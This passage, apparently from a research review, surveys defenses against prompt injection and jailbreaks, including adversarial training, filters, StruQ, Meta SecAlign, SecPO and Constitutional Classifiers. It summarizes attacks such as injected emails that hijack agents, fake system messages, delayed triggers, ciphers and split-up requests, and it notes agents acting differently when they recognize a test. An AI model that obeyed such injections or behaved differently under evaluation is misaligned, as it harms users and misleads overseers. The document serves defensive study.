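In the static test, by contrast, attacks succeeded 18% of the time on five tools outside the training data. The stored prompts in that test were fixed before Gemini 2.5 existed, whereas the language-model attacker could keep revising its prompts until one worked. A developer who ran only the static test could have reported a fivefold improvement on unfamiliar tools and missed a calendar attack that succeeds 19 times out of 20.

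The researchers report an average fall of 47 percentage points in the adaptive test, with individual falls ranging from 5 points to nearly 99. An attacker who can choose a method will choose the language model, so the top rows of the table matter most for security. Even those rows may overstate Gemini 2.5's resistance, because nobody had redesigned the attackers to exploit its training.

### When a better model is easier to hijack

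The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made the defense less effective. A model that is better at following complicated instructions may also be better at following those an attacker has hidden in its data. The small chatbots that Wang and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern with Crescendo, the multi-turn attack.

If this is right, the same training might have achieved more on a weaker model. That doesn't imply a large gain missing from the table, because the language-model attacker already succeeded at least 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, and an unhardened Gemini 2.5 could hardly have done worse. Testing the suggestion would take hardened and unhardened copies of several models that differ in capability, since comparing two generations changes capability and hardening at once.

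If more capable models are harder to make robust, developers who harden each new model in the same way will get less protection from that training over time.

### Training plus a warning

Google DeepMind also tried defenses that don't change the model's weights. Some change the prompt, for example by marking text from untrusted sources, a technique called spotlighting. Others check the data before the model reads it or the answer afterward. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the post that accompanied the study, these defenses did well against fixed attacks, but successful ones such as spotlighting became much less effective once attackers adapted.

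One of the simplest defenses, called Warning, adds a caution to the prompt. With it, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, which had no hardening, and 6.2% of the time on the hardened Gemini 2.5. Hardening removed about two-fifths of the successes that the warning had let through. The warning still seems to account for most of the combined reduction, and it requires no training. But an attacker can study a fixed warning and write around it. Hardening should help most in that case, because an attack that gets past the warning may still fail against the hardened model.

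Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date but also wrote that "no model is completely immune". Its stated goal was to make attacks harder and require more resources, which is the weaker of the two senses in which a defense can hold. By that standard, the email result is a modest success, because the language-model attacker needed about two attempts per success after training, up from about one.

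### From one round to a loop

If each round of training protects mainly against the attacks used in it, a developer can keep finding new attacks and training again. Tseng and colleagues found that nine such rounds were not enough in Go, but a company has more computing power than they did and can release each improved model before outsiders find attacks that work on the previous one.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a loop of this kind for the Atlas browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. While it reasons about an attack, it can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the draft several times before settling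 on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it and releases the updated agent.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. Some of its attacks steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one example, an email in the user's inbox got the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

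OpenAI had been hardening its defenses since long before Atlas launched, but it still discovered a new class of injection that worked, and the December 2025 update followed. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how broadly the new training protects Atlas. It also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that six months later the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, past their guardrails.

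OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an automated attacker of the same name in July 2026. By then, OpenAI's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, but its previous models were still highly vulnerable to GPT-Red. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 (The Hacker News, 2026).

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, the developer's document on the model's safety. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. For instructions hidden in data the agent processes, the average success rate was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of the model.

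The first figure comes from the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, so it is evidence about that family of attacks but little evidence about others. The second covers the threat model that matters for an agent. About one in 27 of those attempts succeeded against Sol, compared with one in 2,000 for the direct attacks. That is far below the rates in the Gemini study, but the two companies used different attackers, tasks and budgets, so the figures don't show whose models are more resistant. OpenAI's figures are also rates per attempt in its own test environments, and an attacker who can send many emails gets many attempts.

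### Google's catalog and its imitation web

Google continually updates its defenses for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of new attacks: human testers, automated testers, outside researchers whom Google pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, and add it to a catalog. A generator then writes synthetic variants, which Google uses to retrain its filters and harden Gemini.

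Google divides the variants into a training set and a validation set to test the filters on examples they were not trained on. But both sets come from the same catalog, so a good validation score shows resistance to new examples of known attacks. The calendar result is a reason not to assume that the filters also resist new kinds of attack. Google also runs simulated attacks with each defense on and off, a control missing from the comparison of two Gemini generations. Gavish reports fewer successful attacks but gives no rates.

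Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an imitation web of thousands of simulated sites that Google built for the agent in its Chrome browser. Engineers can place an injection in a page's text, images or hidden labels, at any step of a task. Much of the work went into keeping the agent from noticing it was being tested. At first, a parameter in the page's address selected the attack, but the models often spotted the parameter, so engineers moved the selection to a part of the web request that doesn't show in the address.

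This affects how far any of these results can be trusted. An agent that becomes careful when it recognizes a test will look robust in the laboratory but may behave differently on a real website. Training on pages that look artificial could also teach the agent to be careful only on such pages.

The imitation web also sped up the production of attacks. According to Mediasat's *Google создала изолированный интернет для проверки ИИ-агентов Chrome* (2026), an engineer working by hand prepares and checks a few dozen attacks a day, while the automated system produces more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer.

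### A bigger pile of attacks

A thousand variants may contain only a handful of ideas. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology looked into this in *PIPETTE* (2026). The usual way to collect training data is to run an automated attacker and keep everything that works:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}=\{(t_u,\,t_{\text{adv}},\,d_{\text{adv}})\ :\ \Phi_{t_{\text{adv}}}(\tau')=1\}$$

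Here *t*ᵤ is the user's task, *t*_adv is what the attacker wants done, *d*_adv is the injected text and τ′ is what the agent did after reading it. Φ is 1 if the attack succeeded. This rule does not depend on whether the injection resembles ones already in the set.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

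| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken during collection | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result of the retrained model on unseen attacks | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

Training against the better attacker produced the weaker defense. The gap was eight tasks out of 40, a little under two standard errors, and the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

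The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool keeps using a trick once it works. The paid question writers that Kaushik and colleagues studied drifted in much the same way. Both attack tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. The researchers don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

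*AutoPI* (2026) cites a more direct example, in which adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The 5-point rise is small, but even the stricter claim about adversarial training predicts no change rather than an increase. If the result holds up, narrow training can leave a model slightly more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

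The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for new techniques instead of new wordings. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind now does this with its own automated attacker. The PIPETTE system does it too, and also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. Qwen3-4B also finished slightly more ordinary tasks after this training than before, 64.95% against 61.86%, so the training had not made it overcautious. The researchers had not checked their automatic grader of techniques against human judgment, and they expect that a bigger attack budget might raise the success rate.

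*CoDeL* (2026) describes another approach, which trains the attacker and defender together instead of keeping either fixed. The defender then faced AutoDojo, a test that was not used in training and that adapts its injections to each defense. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% for Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. This is better evidence than a static test, but AutoDojo is built on AgentDojo, the set of office-style tasks the defender had trained on, so the test used new attacks in a familiar setting. A change of setting, from email to calendar, removed most of Gemini 2.5's protection against a fluent attacker.

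Google no longer relies on the model alone. Its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules outside the model limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, "because no detector catches every injection attempt". Such a rule works equally well against an injection nobody has seen before, because it never reads the injection. But it covers only leaks through links, and an agent that has to send emails and accept invitations needs some permissions that a hijacker could use.

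## Twelve published defenses retested with attacks fitted to them

Developers usually test their own defenses, and they rarely try as hard to break them as to build them. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, put that effort into breaking twelve published defenses. They released the study in October 2025, and USENIX Security, an academic computer security conference, published it in 2026. Three of the twelve defenses train the model itself, and these bear most directly on whether training on generated attacks protects against new ones.

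### Four kinds of defense and four kinds of attacker

Some of the defenses only change the prompt. They include spotlighting, which Google DeepMind also tried on Gemini; Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data; and RPO, which tunes a protective prompt against known jailbreaks. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers retrain the model. Other defenses are filters, which are separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The remaining two defenses rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls, the data probably caused them.

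Nasr and colleagues tested the defenses using gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model repeatedly revises earlier attempts, and human attackers. For each defense, they picked the attackers they expected to work best.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Attackers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search, people | Above 95% (search) |
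| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search, people | Above 95% (search) |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 98% and 96% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Search, people | 96% (search) |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search, people | Above 90% for each (search) |
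| Filter | PIGuard | Search, people | 71% (search) |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search, people | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design (search) |

The attackers had ample resources and often more information than an outsider would have. The reinforcement-learning attacker got 32 sessions of five attempts at each target. Against the three trained defenses and RPO, its score depended at least partly on the probability the model assigned to the forbidden answer, which an ordinary user can't see. The search attacker got up to 800 attempts per task and saw the agent's output after each one. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score. The human attackers, who competed for $20,000 in prizes, could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls while it worked.

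### How StruQ teaches a model to ignore its data

A language model normally reads instructions and outside data as one stream of text, so *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. A program in front of the model places the prompt and the data in slots marked with reserved tokens, and deletes those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge a boundary.

The model then has to learn what the slots mean. The researchers began with a standard collection of instructions, data and good answers, and altered it as follows:

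1. They left half of the examples unchanged, to preserve the model's general ability.
2. In a quarter of them, they added a random second instruction from the same collection to the data.
3. In the last quarter, they added a fake answer and imitation boundary markers before the second instruction, as though the first task were already finished.
4. In every case, the correct answer remained the answer to the original instruction.

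Examples without data stayed unchanged. Building the training examples requires no search or malicious text, because the injected instructions are ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. The examples teach the model to ignore any instruction in the data slot.

Before StruQ's training, simple hand-made injections succeeded up to 96% of the time against two 7-billion-parameter models on 208 tasks. Afterward, they succeeded at most 2% of the time. Two automated attacks, TAP and GCG, were harder to stop. On Llama 7B, TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% and GCG's fell from 97% to 58%. On Mistral 7B, TAP's fell from 100% to 36% and GCG's fell from 99% to 56%. The training had included neither attack, so some protection carried over to new methods under the same threat model.

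Chen and colleagues suggest why the protection did not carry over further. Their training injections were unrelated to the user's task, while TAP wrote a different injection for each task, and 68% of those it wrote against the trained models were closely related in meaning to the user's request. They also attacked their own system with nine kinds of near-copies of the real boundary markers, which worked at most 1% of the time. Those attacks tested the separation of the slots much more than what the model had learned about fluent text.

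### Meta SecAlign and the shortcut

Meta SecAlign keeps the separate slot for data and changes the training. Its developers, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, use direct preference optimization, which Zephyr's developers had used to make their chatbot more helpful. Each training example has an input *x* that contains an injection, a wanted answer *y*_w that does the user's task, and an unwanted answer *y*_l that does the injected one. Training minimizes

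$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. As the model comes to favor the wanted answer more than the original model did, *m* rises, and at *m* = 2 the loss is 0.13.

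An earlier version, SecAlign, trained the model on generated attacks that always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. On AgentDojo's office-style tasks with no attack, the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model completed 6.2% of tasks, compared with 59.8% for the model without this training.

In Meta SecAlign's training examples, 45% of the injections came at the end of the data and 45% at the beginning. The remaining 10% used a fake answer, which only makes sense at the end. The original model wrote the training answers so that training wouldn't change its style. The trained model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the benchmark's stored attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. The training data contained only general instructions and no tool use, so this protection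 carried over to an unfamiliar kind of work. GCG was again the exception. It still succeeded 47.1% of the time on a simpler set of tasks, about half its success rate against the untrained model.

### Results against the three trained defenses

The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case Nasr and colleagues tested. Most of its successful attempts against the trained defenses were written to look like messages from the system that runs the model. These resemble the fake boundaries in StruQ's training data, so the training failed against attacks similar to those it covered.

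The same type of attacker reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench's harmful requests, even though Circuit Breakers trains on harmful answers instead of jailbreaks and so might not have had the same weakness.

The study gives the most detail on Meta SecAlign, because it ran the same search against Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Meta SecAlign started from. The table shows results on 80 AgentDojo tasks. Its last column counts only the tasks on which the search succeeded.

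| Model | Stored attack | Search attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 64% | 93 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defense | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Meta SecAlign reduced the stored attack's successes by about 86% but the search's by only 4%. Adding PIGuard gave more protection, but the combination completed 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73% for Meta SecAlign alone. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, resisted the search better than Meta SecAlign, presumably because of protective training by OpenAI.

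Other researchers have since found gaps in Meta SecAlign with different attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes injections that have no effect until a later user message triggers them. Across 2,002 AgentDojo episodes, ordinary injections never succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter model, but the delayed ones succeeded 11.8% of the time, always at the later message. By then the instruction is in the conversation history, a case that single-turn training did not cover. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms on unrelated models, and these algorithms raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 82% to 100%.

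### Filters and people

Filters are attractive because a developer can add one without changing the model. Three of the four filters in the study learned mainly from mixtures of harmless text and known attacks, while the workings of the fourth, Google's Model Armor, are private. Many of the injections that got past the four filters contained nothing that looked harmful out of context. A filter strict enough to stop those would also block many ordinary emails, and the filters already blocked too many. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

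People did better than the automated search, but the size of the gap depends on how their successes are counted. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 attempts. But the human figure pools up to several hundred people, and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search's results considerably.

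The competition's success rates can also be misleading. With the PromptGuard filter, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash worked, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Open competitions mix experts with beginners and people who resubmit the same prompt many times, so the success rate depends heavily on who takes part.

### Two independent retests

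Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller retest in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, covering eight defenses on two small agents and 100 injected tasks. For one defense, adversarial training on a fixed set of attacks, they took an agent built on Vicuna 7B and fine-tuned it on its own correct responses to attacks it had already resisted. The success rate of the stored attacks fell from 56% to 12%. When they tuned attacks to each defense, with full access to the agent, the success rate rose above 50% for all eight. The 56% comes from stored attacks on the undefended agent, so it doesn't show how often tuned attacks would have succeeded against that agent.

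The second retest compared models instead of defenses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model attack recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt. Over 15 rounds, in which the attacker could learn from earlier replies while the defender started afresh each time, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so even an adaptive test with one attacker can miss more than half of what several would find.

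### How far the argument goes

Nasr and colleagues explain the trained defenses' failure by comparing them with image classifiers. They argue that in both cases, training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly, while optimizing attacks during training protects only against attacks in the space searched.

StruQ and Meta SecAlign fit the first half of this explanation well, since their developers made the injections from templates without looking for the model's weak points, but neither can test the second half. Data Sentinel comes closer to testing it, because its developers fine-tuned the detector against an attacker that optimizes, and the reinforcement-learning attacker still redirected the protected model in every case. This result covers only one detector on two simple classification tasks, so it supports the second half only weakly.

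The number of attempts the attackers were allowed is a weaker objection to the study than it seems. Against Meta SecAlign, the median success took 37 attempts out of a permitted 800, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The feedback attackers received probably mattered more. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant doesn't see its reasoning or a score, but anyone can download Meta SecAlign and practice on a private copy, as attackers did with KataGo. A model that only its developer can run is harder for an outsider to attack, so the study's figures may overstate the danger for such models.

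Knowing the design also helps an attacker, though less than one might expect. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Security researchers generally assume that attackers know the design, because it may leak.

The attackers, tasks and models differ from one defense to the next, so attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard don't show that Circuit Breakers is weaker. For StruQ and Circuit Breakers, the study reports the attacker's success only against the defended model. These defenses may still have made the attacker need many more attempts, as Meta SecAlign did.

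The extra attempts needed are the best case for the trained defenses. The prompting defenses added fewer on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the median was 13 attempts without a defense and 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside data, because their attack was bound to fail against those systems in most of the chosen tasks. The twelve failures are therefore not evidence against defenses of that type. Such systems suit a limited range of work, though, since an agent often has to read an email before it can know what to do next.

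Results against a single defense vary widely with the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 5.0% of the time against a Meta SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 12.5% of the time against one of Qwen3-4B. But the same attacks were weak even against the undefended models, succeeding only about 14% and 32% of the time.

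### Training on attacks optimized against the model

In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the second half of the argument more directly in *SecPO*. Some of them belong to the group behind StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and one co-author, Chawin Sitawarin, ran the search attacks in the twelve-defense study. The team blames Meta SecAlign's failure on weak training attacks and on the training objective itself.

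To get stronger attacks, they ran a search inside the training loop. For each of 19,157 examples, a language model proposed eight injections, the current version of the model answered them, and a judge scored the answers. The search, an adapted version of PAIR, repeated this 30 times, which made 240 injections per example and about 4.6 million in all. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 data-center GPUs.

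The problem with the objective lies in π_ref. Meta SecAlign measures progress against the original model's response to the injected input, and the original model tends to obey injections. A model can therefore earn a low loss by obeying much less often than a very obedient starting point. SecPO instead measures against the original model's response to the same input without the injection, which changes the margin to

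$$m_{\mathrm{SecPO}}=m-\beta\Delta$$

Here Δ is how far the injection shifts the original model's preference toward the unwanted answer. Suppose β is 0.1, Δ is 30 and *m* has reached 2. An example's weight in the next update is σ(−*m*), which is 0.12 under the old objective. Under the new one, the margin is −1 and the weight is 0.73, so training continues to emphasize the injections that most affected the original model.

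The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of attacks that SecPO's training did not use. The genetic search is the search attack from the twelve-defense study. PISmith is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | Attack | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
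| | TAP, 800 attempts | 100 | 84.6 | 12.2 |
| | PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.7 | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, general instructions | Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| | TAP, 800 attempts | 100 | 90.1 | 12.5 |
| | PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1 | 94.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, AgentDojo | Genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |

On AgentDojo, that is 7 of 80 tasks for SecPO and 63 for Meta SecAlign. The models did ordinary work about as well as before. Training on stronger attacks alone cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new objective cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

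These results support the claim that attacks optimized during training give robustness, but they complicate the claim that training on a fixed set does not. Chen and colleagues ran the search only against Llama, then trained Qwen on the saved injections, and Qwen did about as well. Qwen's robustness may therefore have come from the strength and variety of the attacks, even though the search had targeted a different model.

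The protection also extended to agent tasks, although the training data contained none. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 had lost nearly all its protection against a fluent attacker when the tool changed from email to a calendar. In 123 test cases with injections in more than one tool's output, 4 attacks succeeded against SecPO and 41 against Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign's developers had not tested attacks spread over several messages.

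It is less clear how new the attacks were. PAIR, TAP, the genetic search and PISmith all use a language model to write fluent injections, and all give the attacker control of the same data. A cautious reading is that SecPO protects against fluent injections from automated attackers, a broad space that may be the one its training searched. Chen and colleagues also report some improvement against GCG. The AgentDojo figures for both defenses come from tests that also repeated the user prompt, as in Prompt Sandwiching.

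These figures all come from SecPO's developers, and the attacks were general methods rather than ones designed to defeat SecPO. Meta SecAlign also looked strong when its developers published it, with an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo. SecPO has already faced much harder tests than that, but human competitors, who succeeded against all 29 combinations in the earlier study, have not yet attacked it.

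## Safety classifiers trained on synthetic jailbreaks

Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated were trained on known attacks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generated attacks from a written description of the content it wanted to block and used them to train its own filters, called Constitutional Classifiers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that they first fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but the training did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

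### From written rules to training data

The constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language, with one part for forbidden content and one for allowed content. The published example concerns chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, for instance, and allows high-school chemistry and facts about household products. It also lists harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, as allowed, because these classifiers cover only one subject. The researchers turn the rules into training data as follows:

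1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for every category, and then answers them.
2. Another model discards any refusals that slipped in.
3. The researchers transform the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the developer's standing instructions, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes.
4. In some versions, a language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
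5. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the result.

The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learns to block any attempt to set up a code with the chatbot, whatever the code is for. The output classifier reads only the answer, and has to judge it while the user is already reading the first lines. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimizes

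$$L=\lambda L_{\text{next}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *T* is the number of tokens. *L*_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from an ordinary language model. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it cut in too late 117 times.

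### Why a category might cover more than a list of attacks

R2D2 seems to have learned partly to react to the look of a GCG suffix. The constitutional training data makes that shortcut less useful, because a forbidden request appears in plain English, in translation and inside a role-play, and is labeled "harmful" each time. In at least the first version, harmless examples were transformed too, so the form alone didn't reveal the label. A classifier does well on such data by recognizing the subject in any of these forms, and if it learns to do that, an unfamiliar form should matter less.

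The output classifier has the further advantage that forbidden information reads much the same whichever jailbreak produced it. Circuit Breakers relies on a similar idea inside the model. To get past both classifiers, an attacker has to disguise the request and also get the chatbot to write the answer in a disguised form that the attacker can read.

This protection is limited to the subjects in the constitution, because the classifiers aren't trained to recognize harmful subjects that its rules leave out. The classifiers are also language models, so an attacker can try to fool them directly.

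### Two months of paid attacks

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about people without expertise who want to carry out a long technical process, because they need detailed, correct answers to many questions and can't check them. They therefore tested for universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject and draw out highly detailed, specific answers.

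The researchers ran a bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, through HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They gave participants ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of the system, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten. A language model graded each answer against a list of points from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

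None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that threshold, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader more than the classifiers, either by asking a milder version of the question or by getting very long answers that happened to touch on many of the listed points.

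The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking that much traffic leaves an attacker much less room, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would withstand attacks.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different setups to see which parts of the defense had mattered. A model with no safety training gave passing answers to about 16% of them, which is probably an underestimate because participants had changed the questions to get them past the classifiers. Claude's ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. An improved version did better while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, but that result comes from a static test, since nobody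 had attacked that version.

They also estimated how much the classifiers would hinder a long project. Suppose an unguarded model gets an attacker through each step 95% of the time. The guarded model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed answer, which works half the time, the other 40%. The chance of getting through a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. Over ten steps, the chance of completing the project falls from about 60% to about 7%. Over 50 steps, the researchers estimate that it falls by five orders of magnitude.

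Their calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption is especially generous here because a universal jailbreak's successes are, by definition, correlated. Once someone has such a jailbreak, the 60% rises to close to 100% for every step.

### Held-out jailbreaks, and the cost in refusals

The second experiment protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a new pair of smaller classifiers trained only on the chemical-weapons constitution. The researchers built jailbreaks for ten questions and set aside 5,681 that used techniques and transformations missing from the training data. Some of these were entirely new, and some were designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of successful attempts from 86% to less than 5%.

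That is one of the largest reductions in this field for attacks left out of training. However, the developers ran a static test and wrote both the training transformations and the held-out ones. They also chose the classifiers' thresholds partly to maximize detection on their jailbreak dataset, so the test data may have slightly influenced the system.

The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. One explanation is that the held-out techniques change the prompt, which the output classifier never sees. Sharma and colleagues add that unfamiliar jailbreaks often damaged the chatbot's answers, which made them look more suspicious. The first explanation fits the argument for filtering by content, but the second is less reassuring because a cleaner jailbreak would not cause that damage.

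Adding more data or more kinds of transformation to the training set generally made the classifiers more robust. Automated attacks improved the prototype, but the researchers left them out of the second version because the supposedly harmless examples they produced were too similar to forbidden content and interfered with training.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and raised compute use by 23.7%. Both increases were much smaller than the prototype's. People who work in chemistry would notice a bigger difference, because the classifiers wrongly blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

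### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. According to Anthropic's updated post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants cleared all eight levels. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline case.

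The most successful strategies were ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. Most of these were hardly new kinds of attack, since the training method includes known jailbreaks and rewordings and teaches the input classifier to block coded communication in particular. Anthropic's descriptions are brief, but they suggest that the winners found new versions of known attacks, much as the Go adversaries kept finding new rings.

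Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants had a fixed target.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two broader weaknesses found in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the chatbot put them together, so the input classifier never sees the request whole. In an output obfuscation attack, the chatbot answers in substituted terms or metaphors that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Both attacks exploit the split between the input and output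 classifiers, each of which sees only half the conversation.

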